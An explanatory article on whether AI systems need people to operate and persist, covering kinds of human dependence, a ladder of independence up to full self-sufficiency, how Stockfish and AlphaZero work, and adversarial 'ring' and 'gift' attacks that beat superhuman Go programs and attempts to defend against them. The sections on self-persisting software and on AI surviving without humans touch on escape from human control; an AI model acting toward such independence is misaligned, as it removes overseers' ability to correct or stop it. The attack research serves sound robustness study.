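# Whether AI systems need people to operate and persist, and what superhuman chess engines do and do not show

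## What does it mean for an AI system to need people?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for work that otherwise takes human thought, such as playing chess, translating a letter or writing software. An AI system is superhuman at a task if it does better than the best human under stated conditions. Stockfish, a free chess program that runs on an ordinary laptop, is superhuman at chess. But people wrote Stockfish, somebody has to start it, and other people made the laptop and keep the electricity on. The systems behind products like ChatGPT, which run in warehouses full of specialised chips, depend on people in the same ways, on a much larger scale.

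From facts like these some writers draw a strong conclusion. People make AI systems, run them and keep them up, so if the people went away every AI system would stop. The superhuman ones would stop along with the rest, because no amount of skill at a task mends a cooling pump or staffs a power station. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, state the claim about as fully as anyone has: "Without human inputs, AI systems are incapable of maintaining themselves." Their list of what machines would have to take over runs from mining, shipping and the metals trade through power plants, chip factories and data centres to the laying of internet cables, with all the logistics in between. (They also infer that a superintelligent AI would want to preserve humanity, which is a further step and needs its own argument.)

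This is hard to dispute as a description of the present. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI research organisation METR who doubts that the need will last very long, agrees that AI systems clearly lack the abilities to do without people today. People disagree about how much follows from this, and much of the disagreement comes from the word "need". A chess program needs a programmer to write it, a person to give it a position, an electrician and a chip factory. These needs are very different, and a system can lose one and keep the rest.

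### Networks, models and agents

Most current AI systems rest on neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Numbers go in (the pixels of a picture, the pieces of a text, the squares of a chessboard), the computer multiplies and adds them, layer after layer, using stored numbers known as weights, and other numbers come out. Nobody types in the weights. Training finds them: the computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output lies from the wanted one, and nudges every weight so as to shrink that error. If L is the error and w is one weight, the simplest version of the step is

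w(new) = w(old) − η × ∂L/∂w

where ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error grows as w grows, and η is a small step size that the developers pick. The computer repeats this over an enormous number of examples. For the largest models that takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips. Then training stops, and in ordinary use the weights stay as they are. The network goes on computing answers, but nothing it computes changes the weights.

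A large language model is a neural network that developers train on a vast amount of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Since people can put most tasks into words, a single model can attempt many kinds of task, including translation, programming and legal questions. A model that is trained on broad data and has this range is called a general-purpose model.

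An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal, whereas a plain chatbot gives one answer. Software around the model passes its output to a tool, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, then feeds the result back in and repeats. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of the term in the research literature, and companies also define it differently. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses models that direct their own processes and use of tools. Both definitions describe independence in carrying out a task but don't cover who keeps the computer running, and OpenAI's "on your behalf" presupposes a person who wants something done.

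Unlike all of these, Stockfish is a narrow system, built for a single kind of task. Morris and colleagues proposed a scale that measures performance and generality separately, as *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) explains. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) includes an adapted version of their table. The top row for performance is for systems that outperform every human, and its narrow column lists Stockfish and AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and other board games by playing against itself. The general column of that row was empty in 2024. Similarly, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) does not count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a "superintelligence", because it is superhuman in only one domain.

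Language models are harder to classify. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter from a book by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, argues that they became general as soon as developers began training them on unsorted text, because a user can ask them for anything that words can describe. The chapter acknowledges that their performance on a given task may be below, at or above human level. Its argument seems right if "general" refers to the range of tasks a model can attempt. A general-purpose model can attempt many tasks that Stockfish cannot and still lose to it at chess.

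### Four kinds of dependence

To learn what an AI system needs to keep running, it is better to look at the work people do for it, which falls under development, operation, maintenance and supply. Scores for performance or generality don't measure this need.

Development covers design, the choice of data, and training. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) emphasizes this stage, arguing that even when a program learns by playing against itself, people have fixed the range of solutions it can explore and the measure of success. This fairly describes how developers worked at the time, but they don't necessarily have to work that way. Once a model is finished, it hardly needs its developers at all. If every AI researcher resigned, existing models would still answer questions, though work on the next model would suffer.

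Operation covers setting a system's tasks, checking its results and rescuing it when it gets stuck. An intervention is any act by which a person corrects, rescues, restarts, repairs or redirects the system. Even the person using a system often doesn't know how many interventions it needs. Lassiter and Bent cite a user study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent.

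Maintenance means repair, power and cooling. In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) treats the ability to do this as entirely separate from intelligence. He notes that software can move between machines almost freely, but it always needs a machine to run on, and hardware eventually fails. A system might therefore surpass human intellect and still be unable to keep its own computer working. The upkeep he lists includes diagnosing faults, having the right spare part ready, and shielding the equipment from weather and animals. The distinction is sound, but his estimates of how hard each item would be are much less reliable because he got them by asking chatbots for ratings.

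Supply means making new chips and everything needed to make them. A technician can replace a dead part only while the storeroom has spares, and restocking it takes an industrial economy. In Cotra's sketch, the chain starts with mines for high-purity quartz and continues through silicon wafers and the lithography machines that print circuits on them, ending with new buildings and power sources. Of all the things people do for a running system, this is probably the one whose absence would take longest to show, because a data centre with a full storeroom and a working power station could run for a good while after the last chip factory closed.

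In both everyday talk and law, calling an AI system "autonomous" describes little beyond how it operates. The European Union's AI Act includes some degree of autonomy in its definition of an AI system. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) count a system as autonomous even if it produces nothing until a person types something in, provided that the person does not dictate the output. The guidelines also list hardware that every AI system needs, including processors, memory and networking units. A system can therefore be legally autonomous even if a person enters every question by hand and an industry keeps it powered.

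### A ladder of independence

Independence comes in degrees too, and four rungs are enough to keep the arguments apart.

1. Unattended operation. The system runs for a stated time with no intervention, on infrastructure that people maintain. The stated time matters a great deal, since an hour and a year are very different achievements.
2. Persistence as software. The program survives crashes, shutdowns and dead machines by restarting itself or copying itself to other computers. People still maintain those computers, for reasons of their own.
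3. Upkeep of its own hardware. Through robots or other machinery, the system replaces failed parts and keeps the power and cooling going. People still make the parts.
4. Full self-sufficiency. In Cotra's definition, the AI systems have enough machinery to survive and multiply indefinitely if every human died.

An AI system can need people in one respect and not in another. A computer worm, a malicious program that spreads from machine to machine, persists as software without anyone's help, even though the machines' owners would gladly be rid of it. But it depends completely on people for hardware upkeep, because it runs on computers that they buy, power and repair. Two people can therefore both be right about the same program when one says it "runs by itself" and the other says it "could not survive without us". A worm is also very simple compared with Stockfish, which has never copied itself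 anywhere, so the less intelligent of two programs can be the more independent one.

An AI system may "need people" because it cannot do the work itself, or only because people have not handed the work over. Cotra points out that an AI might be capable of running the power stations while people still run them. If everyone then died, the AI could be in serious trouble, however capable it was, because the robots it needed would not already be in place.

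Needing people is also partly a matter of how many, and for what. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss a population of AI systems that relies on unskilled workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do as the AI directs. AI systems today need both people's physical labor and their expertise, but these would need only the labor. Cotra guesses that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions of people, and she would like somebody to map the whole production chain and count them.

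### A chess program on an abandoned laptop

Suppose that the owner of a laptop installs Stockfish, plugs the machine in, turns off its sleep mode and walks out.

A chess engine left alone for an hour may do nothing. An engine such as Stockfish only calculates, while a separate program draws the board and sends the engine text commands under a shared convention, UCI. *The UCI protocol as publicised by Stefan-Meyer Kahlen (ShredderChess)* specifies that the engine should start up and then wait for input. If the owner leaves without entering a position and asking for a move, Stockfish sits idle for the full hour, even though it could beat the world champion. It is working properly but has no task, and setting tasks is part of operation. If the owner instead starts it in "infinite" mode before leaving, it calculates until a stop command arrives, according to *UCI engine communication*, from the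 manual for python-chess, a software library that controls such engines. Stockfish then analyses the position for the whole hour without help, so for that hour it does not need people in the sense of unattended operation.

If the analysis has stopped after a month, the most likely cause is an operating system update that restarted the laptop or a power cut that outlasted the battery. A crash of the program that draws the board would also stop it, because Stockfish quits when its input ends. In each case the Stockfish file is still undamaged on the disk, and restarting it would take only a click or two, but nobody is there to do it. A careful owner could have prevented most of these stoppages with a short script that restarts the analysis and a bigger backup battery. Stockfish would then run without help for a month, perhaps many months, because of the owner's foresight rather than its skill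 at chess.

The script would not be enough for ten years either. Dust clogs the fan, the battery wears out, and the drive or the charger fails, even if someone keeps paying the electricity bill. The laptop then needs maintenance and supply, meaning someone to fit a new part and a factory that still makes it. Stockfish itself would survive, because people who like chess keep installing copies on many other computers. The program does nothing to bring this about, so even its persistence as software depends on people.

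A much stronger engine on the same laptop would have stopped at the same moment. But this case does not show what would happen to every AI system. Stockfish takes in only chess positions and outputs moves, so it cannot process an unpaid bill. An agent built on a language model can. With a bank account and an internet connection, it could try to pay the bill, notice that the laptop was running hot, and order a new fan, though it would still have to find someone to install the fan.

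## How do chess engines beat every human player?

A chess engine stops when its laptop stops, but no human can beat it while it runs. Nobody has solved chess, and there are too many positions to check them all, so an engine looks ahead through a tiny part of the possible continuations and estimates the rest. Chess has about 10^47 possible positions, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). The Stockfish team puts the top speed of version 18 at over 500 million positions a second on the most powerful hardware. At 500 million a second, examining every position once would take about 6 × 10^30 years. Stockfish examines an enormous number of positions and does little arithmetic on each, while DeepMind's AlphaZero examined about a thousandth as many and did far more arithmetic on each.

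### Stockfish: search widely, score cheaply

Suppose Stockfish is playing White and considering a move. It scores positions in pawns, so +1 means that White's advantage is worth about one pawn. Black has two possible replies to the move, one leading to +0.5 and the other to +0.3. Black will pick the second, which is better for Black, so White's move is worth +0.3. Programmers call this method minimax, because the program scores each move as if both sides will pick their best move at every turn it looks ahead.

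Then the program turns to B. The first reply it examines wins a knight for Black and leads to a score of −2.8. Black may have an even better reply, so B is worth at most −2.8 to White, who can already get +0.3 from A. The program therefore drops B without examining Black's other replies. This method is called alpha-beta search. Alpha is the score that the side to move can already count on, beta is the equivalent score for the opponent, and the program abandons a branch as soon as its score falls outside that range. It still finds a move as good as a full minimax search would.

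How much work this saves depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If each side always had 30 legal moves, looking six half-moves ahead (three moves by each side) would mean 30^6, or 729 million, final positions. Alpha-beta search needs only about 54,000 of them if the best move always comes first. No program achieves this, because the best move has to be found by searching. Stockfish approximates this order by running a shallow search, using the results to order the moves for a deeper one, and repeating. It also keeps a large table of positions it has already scored, because different sequences of moves often reach the same position.

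Other cuts are riskier. SPEC's *706.stockfish_r*, the documentation of a processor test built around Stockfish, describes how the program extends interesting lines beyond the basic depth and shortens or discards doubtful ones. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the original AlphaZero paper, lists such rules as they stood in 2016. One of them lets the side to move pass, which chess does not allow. If the position is still good enough for a cut-off after the opponent has had a free move, the program stops searching there, on the assumption that some real move would do at least as well. That is usually right, but in some positions every legal move does harm and passing would be best, so the program needs another rule of thumb to detect them. Rules like these will sometimes discard the right move, and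 the developers accept that because the extra depth wins more games than the mistakes lose.

At the end of each line, the program scores the position. It first plays out any pending captures, because a score taken just after a queen has captured a protected pawn would count the pawn but not the queen about to be captured in return. A small neural network then computes the score. Its design is called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". The first layer, by far the largest, works roughly as a sum of contributions from the pieces on their squares. A move changes only a few of these, so the program subtracts the old contributions and adds the new ones. It recomputes only the small later layers in full. This method and low-precision arithmetic let an ordinary processor still search millions of positions a second, according to SPEC. Stockfish 15, on which SPEC based its test, still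 used a hand-written formula when one side was winning easily. The developers removed the formula in 2023 and left the scoring to the network.

### AlphaZero: learn from self-play, search selectively

AlphaZero's network is much larger and has two outputs. For any position it gives a probability for each move and a value v, which forecasts the result for the player to move on a scale from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a win). The weights start as random numbers, so the first forecasts are worthless. The program then plays games against itself, which is known as self-play. Before each move it runs a search of 800 steps guided by the network and records π(a), the share of the search that went to each move a. When the game ends it records the result z. Training adjusts the weights w to shrink the error

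L = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖w‖²

where p(a) is the network's probability for move a, the sum runs over the legal moves, and λ is a small constant. The squared term measures how far the forecast was from the actual result. The sum gets smaller as the network's probabilities approach the shares from the search, and the last term keeps the weights from growing too large. The search has looked ahead and the network alone has not, so π is normally a better guide than p. By learning to imitate π, the network absorbs some of the looking ahead, and the next search starts from better guesses. No human games enter the loop at any point.

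Human chess concepts still appear in the network. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) fitted simple linear formulas to estimate concepts such as mobility, or how freely the pieces can move, from the numbers inside the network. For many concepts, the formulas worked better with those numbers than with the raw board. Early in training, the count of pieces best predicted the network's forecasts, while king safety and mobility became important later. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation and doesn't prove that the network uses the concepts to choose moves. They also describe AlphaZero's play as superhuman only when the network is combined with search.

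The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. Older versions of the method finished each line with random moves to see who won, but AlphaZero uses the network's value instead. The program builds a tree of positions one at a time. Starting from the position on the board, it follows whichever move has the highest score

Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

and does the same in the next position, until it reaches one that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds it to the tree and updates the average of every move on the path. The symbols mean:

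- Q is the average of the values found so far below the move, from the viewpoint of the player making it.
- P is the probability that the network gave the move before any search.
- N is the number of times the search has visited the position where the choice arises.
- n is the number of times it has followed this particular move.
- c is a constant that sets how strongly the search favours moves it has neglected.

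*Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) gives the rule in this form. The second part of the score is large for a move that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as n grows. Early choices therefore follow the network's ratings, and later ones depend increasingly on the values the search has found, as *Chess AI* (2021) explains. In the original program, c rose slowly during the search, according to *AlphaViT* (2024). With the settings in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020), 800 visits add only about 0.04 to a starting value of 2.5.

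### A small tree by hand

Suppose again that it is White's turn, with two possible moves, A and B. The network gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. We set c to 1 and treat Q as 0 for a move not yet tried. We also count the network's first evaluation of the position as one visit, so N starts at 1.

| Step | N | Score of A | Score of B | Move followed | Value for White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
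| 1 | 1 | 0 + 0.7 × 1/1 = 0.70 | 0 + 0.3 × 1/1 = 0.30 | A | −0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.2 + 0.7 × 1.41/2 = 0.29 | 0 + 0.3 × 1.41/1 = 0.42 | B | +0.4 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.2 + 0.7 × 1.73/2 = 0.41 | 0.4 + 0.3 × 1.73/2 = 0.66 | B | −0.2 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.2 + 0.7 × 2/2 = 0.50 | 0.1 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.30 | A | search continues |

In step 1 the program tries White's move A because the network ranks it highest. It is then Black's turn, and the network rates the new position +0.2 for Black. What is good for one player is equally bad for the other, so the program records −0.2 for A. Because of this low value and the visit A has already had, the program tries B in step 2 and gets a good result.

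In step 3, the program searches one level deeper. It follows B to a position already in the tree, applies the same formula to Black's replies, and follows the likeliest one. The resulting position has a value of −0.2 for White. Averaging this with B's earlier value of +0.4 lowers B to +0.1, so the program goes back to A in step 4.

After 800 steps, or however many the clock allows, the program plays the move it has tried most often rather than the one with the highest average score, because a high average could come from a single lucky try.

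Averaging in this way differs from minimax, where a single reply can settle the value of a move. Silver and colleagues argued that averaging suits neural networks because errors in the network's estimates tend to cancel out, while minimax carries the largest error to the top of the tree. This can't be a general rule, because Stockfish now uses a network competitively with alpha-beta search, but it was a reasonable view in 2017, when no chess program had done so. AlphaZero's selectivity is easier to confirm. According to DeepMind's announcement of the full results, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), a human grandmaster considers hundreds of moves per decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands, and conventional engines tens of millions.

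### What a rating says

Chess players and programmers measure strength by Elo rating. If a player has rating R and the opponent has rating S, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − R)/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. The Stockfish team reports a gain of up to 44 points for version 19 over version 18. Here S − R is −44, the exponent is −0.11, and 10^−0.11 is about 0.776. The expected score is therefore 1/1.776, or about 56%. Twelve wins and 88 draws in 100 games would give that result without a single loss. For version 18 the team reported a gain of up to 46 points over version 17, which works out at 57%.

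These percentages apply only to players in the same pool. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, and testers calculate ratings from games played within one pool. CCRL (2025), a volunteer group that tests engines, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 4081 on its list for Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. On the group's list for ordinary chess at a slower pace, a newer Stockfish is rated about 3650. The two lists are separate pools, so the gap of about 430 points does not show that the older version is stronger.

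Human ratings come from yet another pool, where the best players are rated in the 2800s. If the formula is applied anyway to ratings of 3650 and 2800, it predicts that the human should score less than one point in 100 games. That might be roughly right, but engines and grandmasters play each other far too rarely for anyone to know. Actual games are better evidence where they exist. In 2014 Hikaru Nakamura, then fifth in the world, played four games against Stockfish 5. He had help from an older engine in two of them, and had White and an extra pawn in the other two. He lost each pair of games by 1½ to ½. Stockfish has become much stronger since, and its developers say that version 18 is stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware.

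### AlphaZero's matches

In 2017 Silver and colleagues trained the chess version of AlphaZero for nine hours. That figure is a little misleading, because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, known as TPUs, generated 44 million games while another 64 trained the network. A single chip would have needed about five years to generate the same games. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. It then played 100 games against Stockfish 8 at one minute a move, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none, a score of 64%.

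A fixed minute per move prevents an engine from saving time for hard positions. The peer-reviewed 2018 paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, used conditions closer to a championship's, giving each side three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155 and losing 6. It also beat a newer development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book. It still outscored its opponent when it had a tenth of the thinking time.

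AlphaZero scored 57.5% in the main match, with 839 games drawn. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of about 52 points, close to what a recent Stockfish release gains over the previous one. The comparison is rough because the playing conditions differ and frequent draws reduce rating differences at this level. Still, AlphaZero's lead was modest. It is more surprising that a program could reach this level without learning from human games.

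Players trained with the same method won 91.2% of their games against Elmo, the leading program for shogi (Japanese chess), and 61% against AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier self-taught Go program. *Learning to Play* describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong. The method is general, but the team trained a separate network for each game, so each finished player is still a narrow system. The network trained on chess, for example, cannot play Go.

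### Engines in 2026

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but volunteers rebuilt it from the published method as Leela Chess Zero. For a while, Leela and Stockfish both won championships. Since 2020, Stockfish has won every main event of the Top Chess Engine Championship, one of the two big competitions between engines. AlphaZero has never played these recent versions of Stockfish, but it would very probably lose to them because Stockfish has improved so much since version 8.

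Stockfish won partly by borrowing from its rival, Leela. It kept alpha-beta search but added a neural network, which its developers now train on positions scored by Leela. Version 18 used more than 100 billion positions of Leela data and gave the network extra inputs that show which pieces are under threat. The developers also reported better handling of fortresses, positions where the stronger side can't break through, which have long been difficult for engines. Version 19, released in September 2026, has a redesigned network trained on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network.

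### What people supply

Silver and colleagues describe AlphaZero as starting from a blank slate, with no knowledge of chess beyond the rules. They also report that they matched the network's inputs and outputs to the grid of the board, used the typical number of legal moves to set the amount of random variation in self-play, and limited the length of a game. Most importantly, they gave it the exact rules, which let the program play out any sequence of moves without error and determine for certain who has won. It played 44 million games against itself this way.

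People also wrote the selection formula. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) calls it "handcrafted" but shows that it comes close to the exact solution of a well-defined mathematical problem. People may not be needed for this part in future, since *Monte Carlo Search Algorithms Discovering Monte Carlo Tree Search Exploration Terms* (2024) uses a program to generate alternatives to the second half of the formula. But somebody still has to set up that program and decide what counts as an improvement.

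Much of the continuing human work on Stockfish goes through Fishtest, a testing system that runs on computers lent by volunteers. Contributors submit changes they think will help, and Fishtest plays each changed version against the current one, often for tens of thousands of games, until the statistics favour accepting or rejecting the change. It takes this many games because most improvements are small. A change worth one Elo point raises the expected score from 50% to 50.14%, a difference too small to distinguish from luck in a short match. Fishtest has used more than 20,000 years of processor time and played over ten billion games. The Stockfish notes for version 17.1 say that "reliable availability of testing resources is key" to the engine's progress. Without the volunteers, Stockfish would probably stop improving, or improve much more slowly.

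Stockfish also relies on other software to send it valid positions and commands. According to the notes for version 19, when the engine receives an invalid position or command, it now prints "CRITICAL ERROR", repeats the command with the reason it failed, and immediately shuts down. The developers add that users with a good graphical interface will never encounter these errors. Without one, a single mistyped position can shut the engine down until someone restarts it.

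## Where do superhuman game programs still fail at their own game?

An invalid command stops Stockfish, but superhuman programs also fail in legal positions under the ordinary rules of their game. Researchers have studied these failures most closely in Go.

Ratings tend to hide such failures because they measure average performance. Suppose a program meets opponent o with probability P(o) and has an expected score of s(o) against that opponent. Then

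average case = Σ P(o) s(o)

worst case = the lowest s(o) for any opponent

A program that scores 99% against 999 opponents and 3% against one other still averages 98.9% if it plays them all equally often. The one bad result hardly affects its rating, but anyone who wanted the program to lose would choose that opponent.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling the last of them. A group is "alive" if the opponent can never capture it.

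KataGo, a free Go program that David Wu released in 2019, learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. Researchers measure its search in visits, which correspond to the steps in AlphaZero's search. Without search it plays like a weak professional, and beyond about 128 visits a move it is superhuman. At 512 visits its estimated rating is more than 600 points above the best human's, so under the Elo formula that player should score about three points in 100 games against it.

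### An opponent that beginners can beat

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker started with random weights and played against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger versions and more search as its win rate rose. It learned only from its own moves, and during its search it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run any position through that network but had no access to its weights. On the board, the attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

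The attacker first won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Two passes in a row end the game, and the attacker was ahead at that point under the scoring rules for computer Go. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the trick stopped working completely. When they repeated the training against the patched program, they got a different and much more serious attack.

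The new attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits a move. More search helped KataGo only a little. At ten million visits a move, which would take over an hour on a high-end home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

The attacker is also bad at Go. Wang and colleagues put it on a public Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. A novice on the research team also beat it. A beginner can therefore beat the attacker, which beats KataGo, which beats every human. Ratings can't represent this cycle because they give each player a single number.

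### The ring

The attacker first places a small group of stones that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it. KataGo's surrounding stones join into a ring, which Go researchers call a cyclic group. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and fills the empty points next to it until it captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

In one game that Wang and colleagues describe, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The attacker began the inner group at move 20 and started to surround the ring around move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189, with moves that a person with a few months' experience might have found. After that the game was lost, though it went on for another 109 moves. In these games KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses very late, often one move before the capture.

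Wu suggested that networks like KataGo's misjudge groups of stones that loop back on themselves, which hardly ever occur in normal play. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points on the board. Wu proposed that the network may therefore have learned a local way of checking whether a group is alive, which fails when the group forms a loop.

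Extra search partly makes up for the bad judgement. In ten positions where KataGo had made a mistake at 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight with 500,000. But the attacker trained against stronger search had learned to set its traps more moves ahead. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the server, a version of KataGo that the team had not set up. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players used the ring against several more superhuman programs.

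Pelrine learned the method from a program, so this isn't quite a case of human insight beating a machine. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. But once people had seen the method, they could understand it and use it against programs they had never studied.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

Wu responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with the attack already under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against the retrained network, even when KataGo had only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits by using a slightly different ring.

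In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three defences more systematically. They trained new attackers against each defended program, because a known attack is much easier to block than one that adapts.

By then, Wu had been using the simplest defence, training KataGo on attack positions, for a year. It failed against a new ring attack and against a "gift" attack that uses no ring. In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group that KataGo had counted as dead survives. Wu added both attacks to the training data in February 2024. By May, the gift attack no longer won at all, and the ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which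 builds a larger, oblong ring, and it won 75% of games.

The second defence alternated between training the defender and training an attacker for nine rounds. In each round, the defender trained until it could beat the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained until it could beat the new defender or the computing budget ran out. The defender played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill. With a moderate amount of search, it won nearly all its games against every attacker it had trained against. The final attacker, which it had not trained against, still won more than half of its games against the defender at 4,096 visits.

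For the third defence, the team replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which cuts the board into small patches and can combine information from any of them within a layer. They trained it from scratch by self-play. It reached the level of top professionals and won two of three games against professional players. It still could not cope with rings, so Wu's guess about convolutional networks is not the whole explanation.

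The table shows results from the longer version of *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). The attacker had 600 visits per move throughout. The cost column compares the total computing used to train the attacker, including the earlier versions it started from, with the computing used for the defender.

| Defender | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training cost as share of defender's |
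|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Final ring attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Final ring attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
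| After nine rounds | Separately trained ring attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The success of these attacks depends heavily on how much the defender searches. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the nine rounds gave some protection. The gift attack also weakens quickly as KataGo searches more, but the ring attacks still win many games at 65,536 visits. The defenders built on KataGo's own networks are superhuman with far less search than that, while the vision transformer is weaker and needs about that much to overtake the best humans.

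The 467% mostly reflects how briefly the team trained the transformer, rather than a successful defence. Adapting the existing attacker to it took 409 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics chip), compared with 563 to train the transformer. Without adaptation, the attacker still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. For the large ring, the extra training took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of what KataGo had used by May 2024.

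### Why the repairs don't last

The ring attacks all look alike to a person, and anyone who knows how to stop one can almost certainly stop the others. But training the networks on one kind of ring gave them little protection against a ring with a different shape inside it. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers to find new attacks also took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that defending against any fixed attack was quick and easy. Training on a large enough collection of attacks might therefore be enough to protect the networks, if someone found a way to produce the attacks with less computing.

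One experiment shows that the ring itself causes the error. The team built a position on a small 11-by-11 board in which Black was winning. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When the team swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate dropped to 1.7%, which was about right.

With convolutional networks ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely one. A program that plays only against a copy of itself faces an opponent with the same habits. If it never builds rings, it doesn't learn to judge them, and its training games don't reveal the weakness. Consistent with this, both the transformer and a convolutional network trained for comparison became more vulnerable to the original attacker as they grew stronger.

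The transformer's loss to a professional, Ryan Li, fits the same explanation. Li won with the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening sequence in one corner of the board. Early versions of KataGo also misplayed it, until people added positions from the sequence to the training by hand. The transformer had not trained on those positions. In a second game, Li agreed to avoid the Flying Dagger and lost.

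The evidence that self-play causes these failures is still circumstantial. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that the cause could be deep learning more generally, and they did not train a Go program by a different method to find out. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, as some programs for other games do.

As a later repair, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) proposes a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. Tseng and colleagues describe this hybrid as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable. In May 2024 KataGo also began releasing larger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack. Today's KataGo may not lose to the same rings, but someone might still be able to train an attacker that beats it.

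### Fortresses and mirror images in chess

The known blind spots of chess engines are less dramatic. The classic example is the fortress, a position where the side with more material can't break through. In 2017 the Penrose Institute, founded by the physicist Roger Penrose, published an extreme one. Besides the kings, White has only four pawns, while Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. Black is 29 points ahead by the usual values (nine for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop, one for a pawn). Engines at the time scored the position as an easy win for Black, but White can hold a draw.

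A person can see why by checking which pieces can move. Black's king, queen and rooks are boxed in behind a wall of blocked pawns. Black's three bishops can move, but only on dark squares, and White's pawns all stand on light ones. If White keeps the king on light squares and never opens the wall by capturing a rook, Black can't make progress. After fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, White can claim a draw.

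An engine that relies on search has trouble with fortresses because neither side can make progress. It can look forty half-moves ahead and still score Black 29 points up at the end of every quiet line, because the fifty-move rule allows a draw only after a hundred. The score stays high unless the engine's scoring network recognises the fortress. Stockfish 18's developers say it handles fortresses better, but that doesn't guarantee it will recognise every one. In practice, an engine usually loses at most half a point this way, by steering into a draw it has scored as a win.

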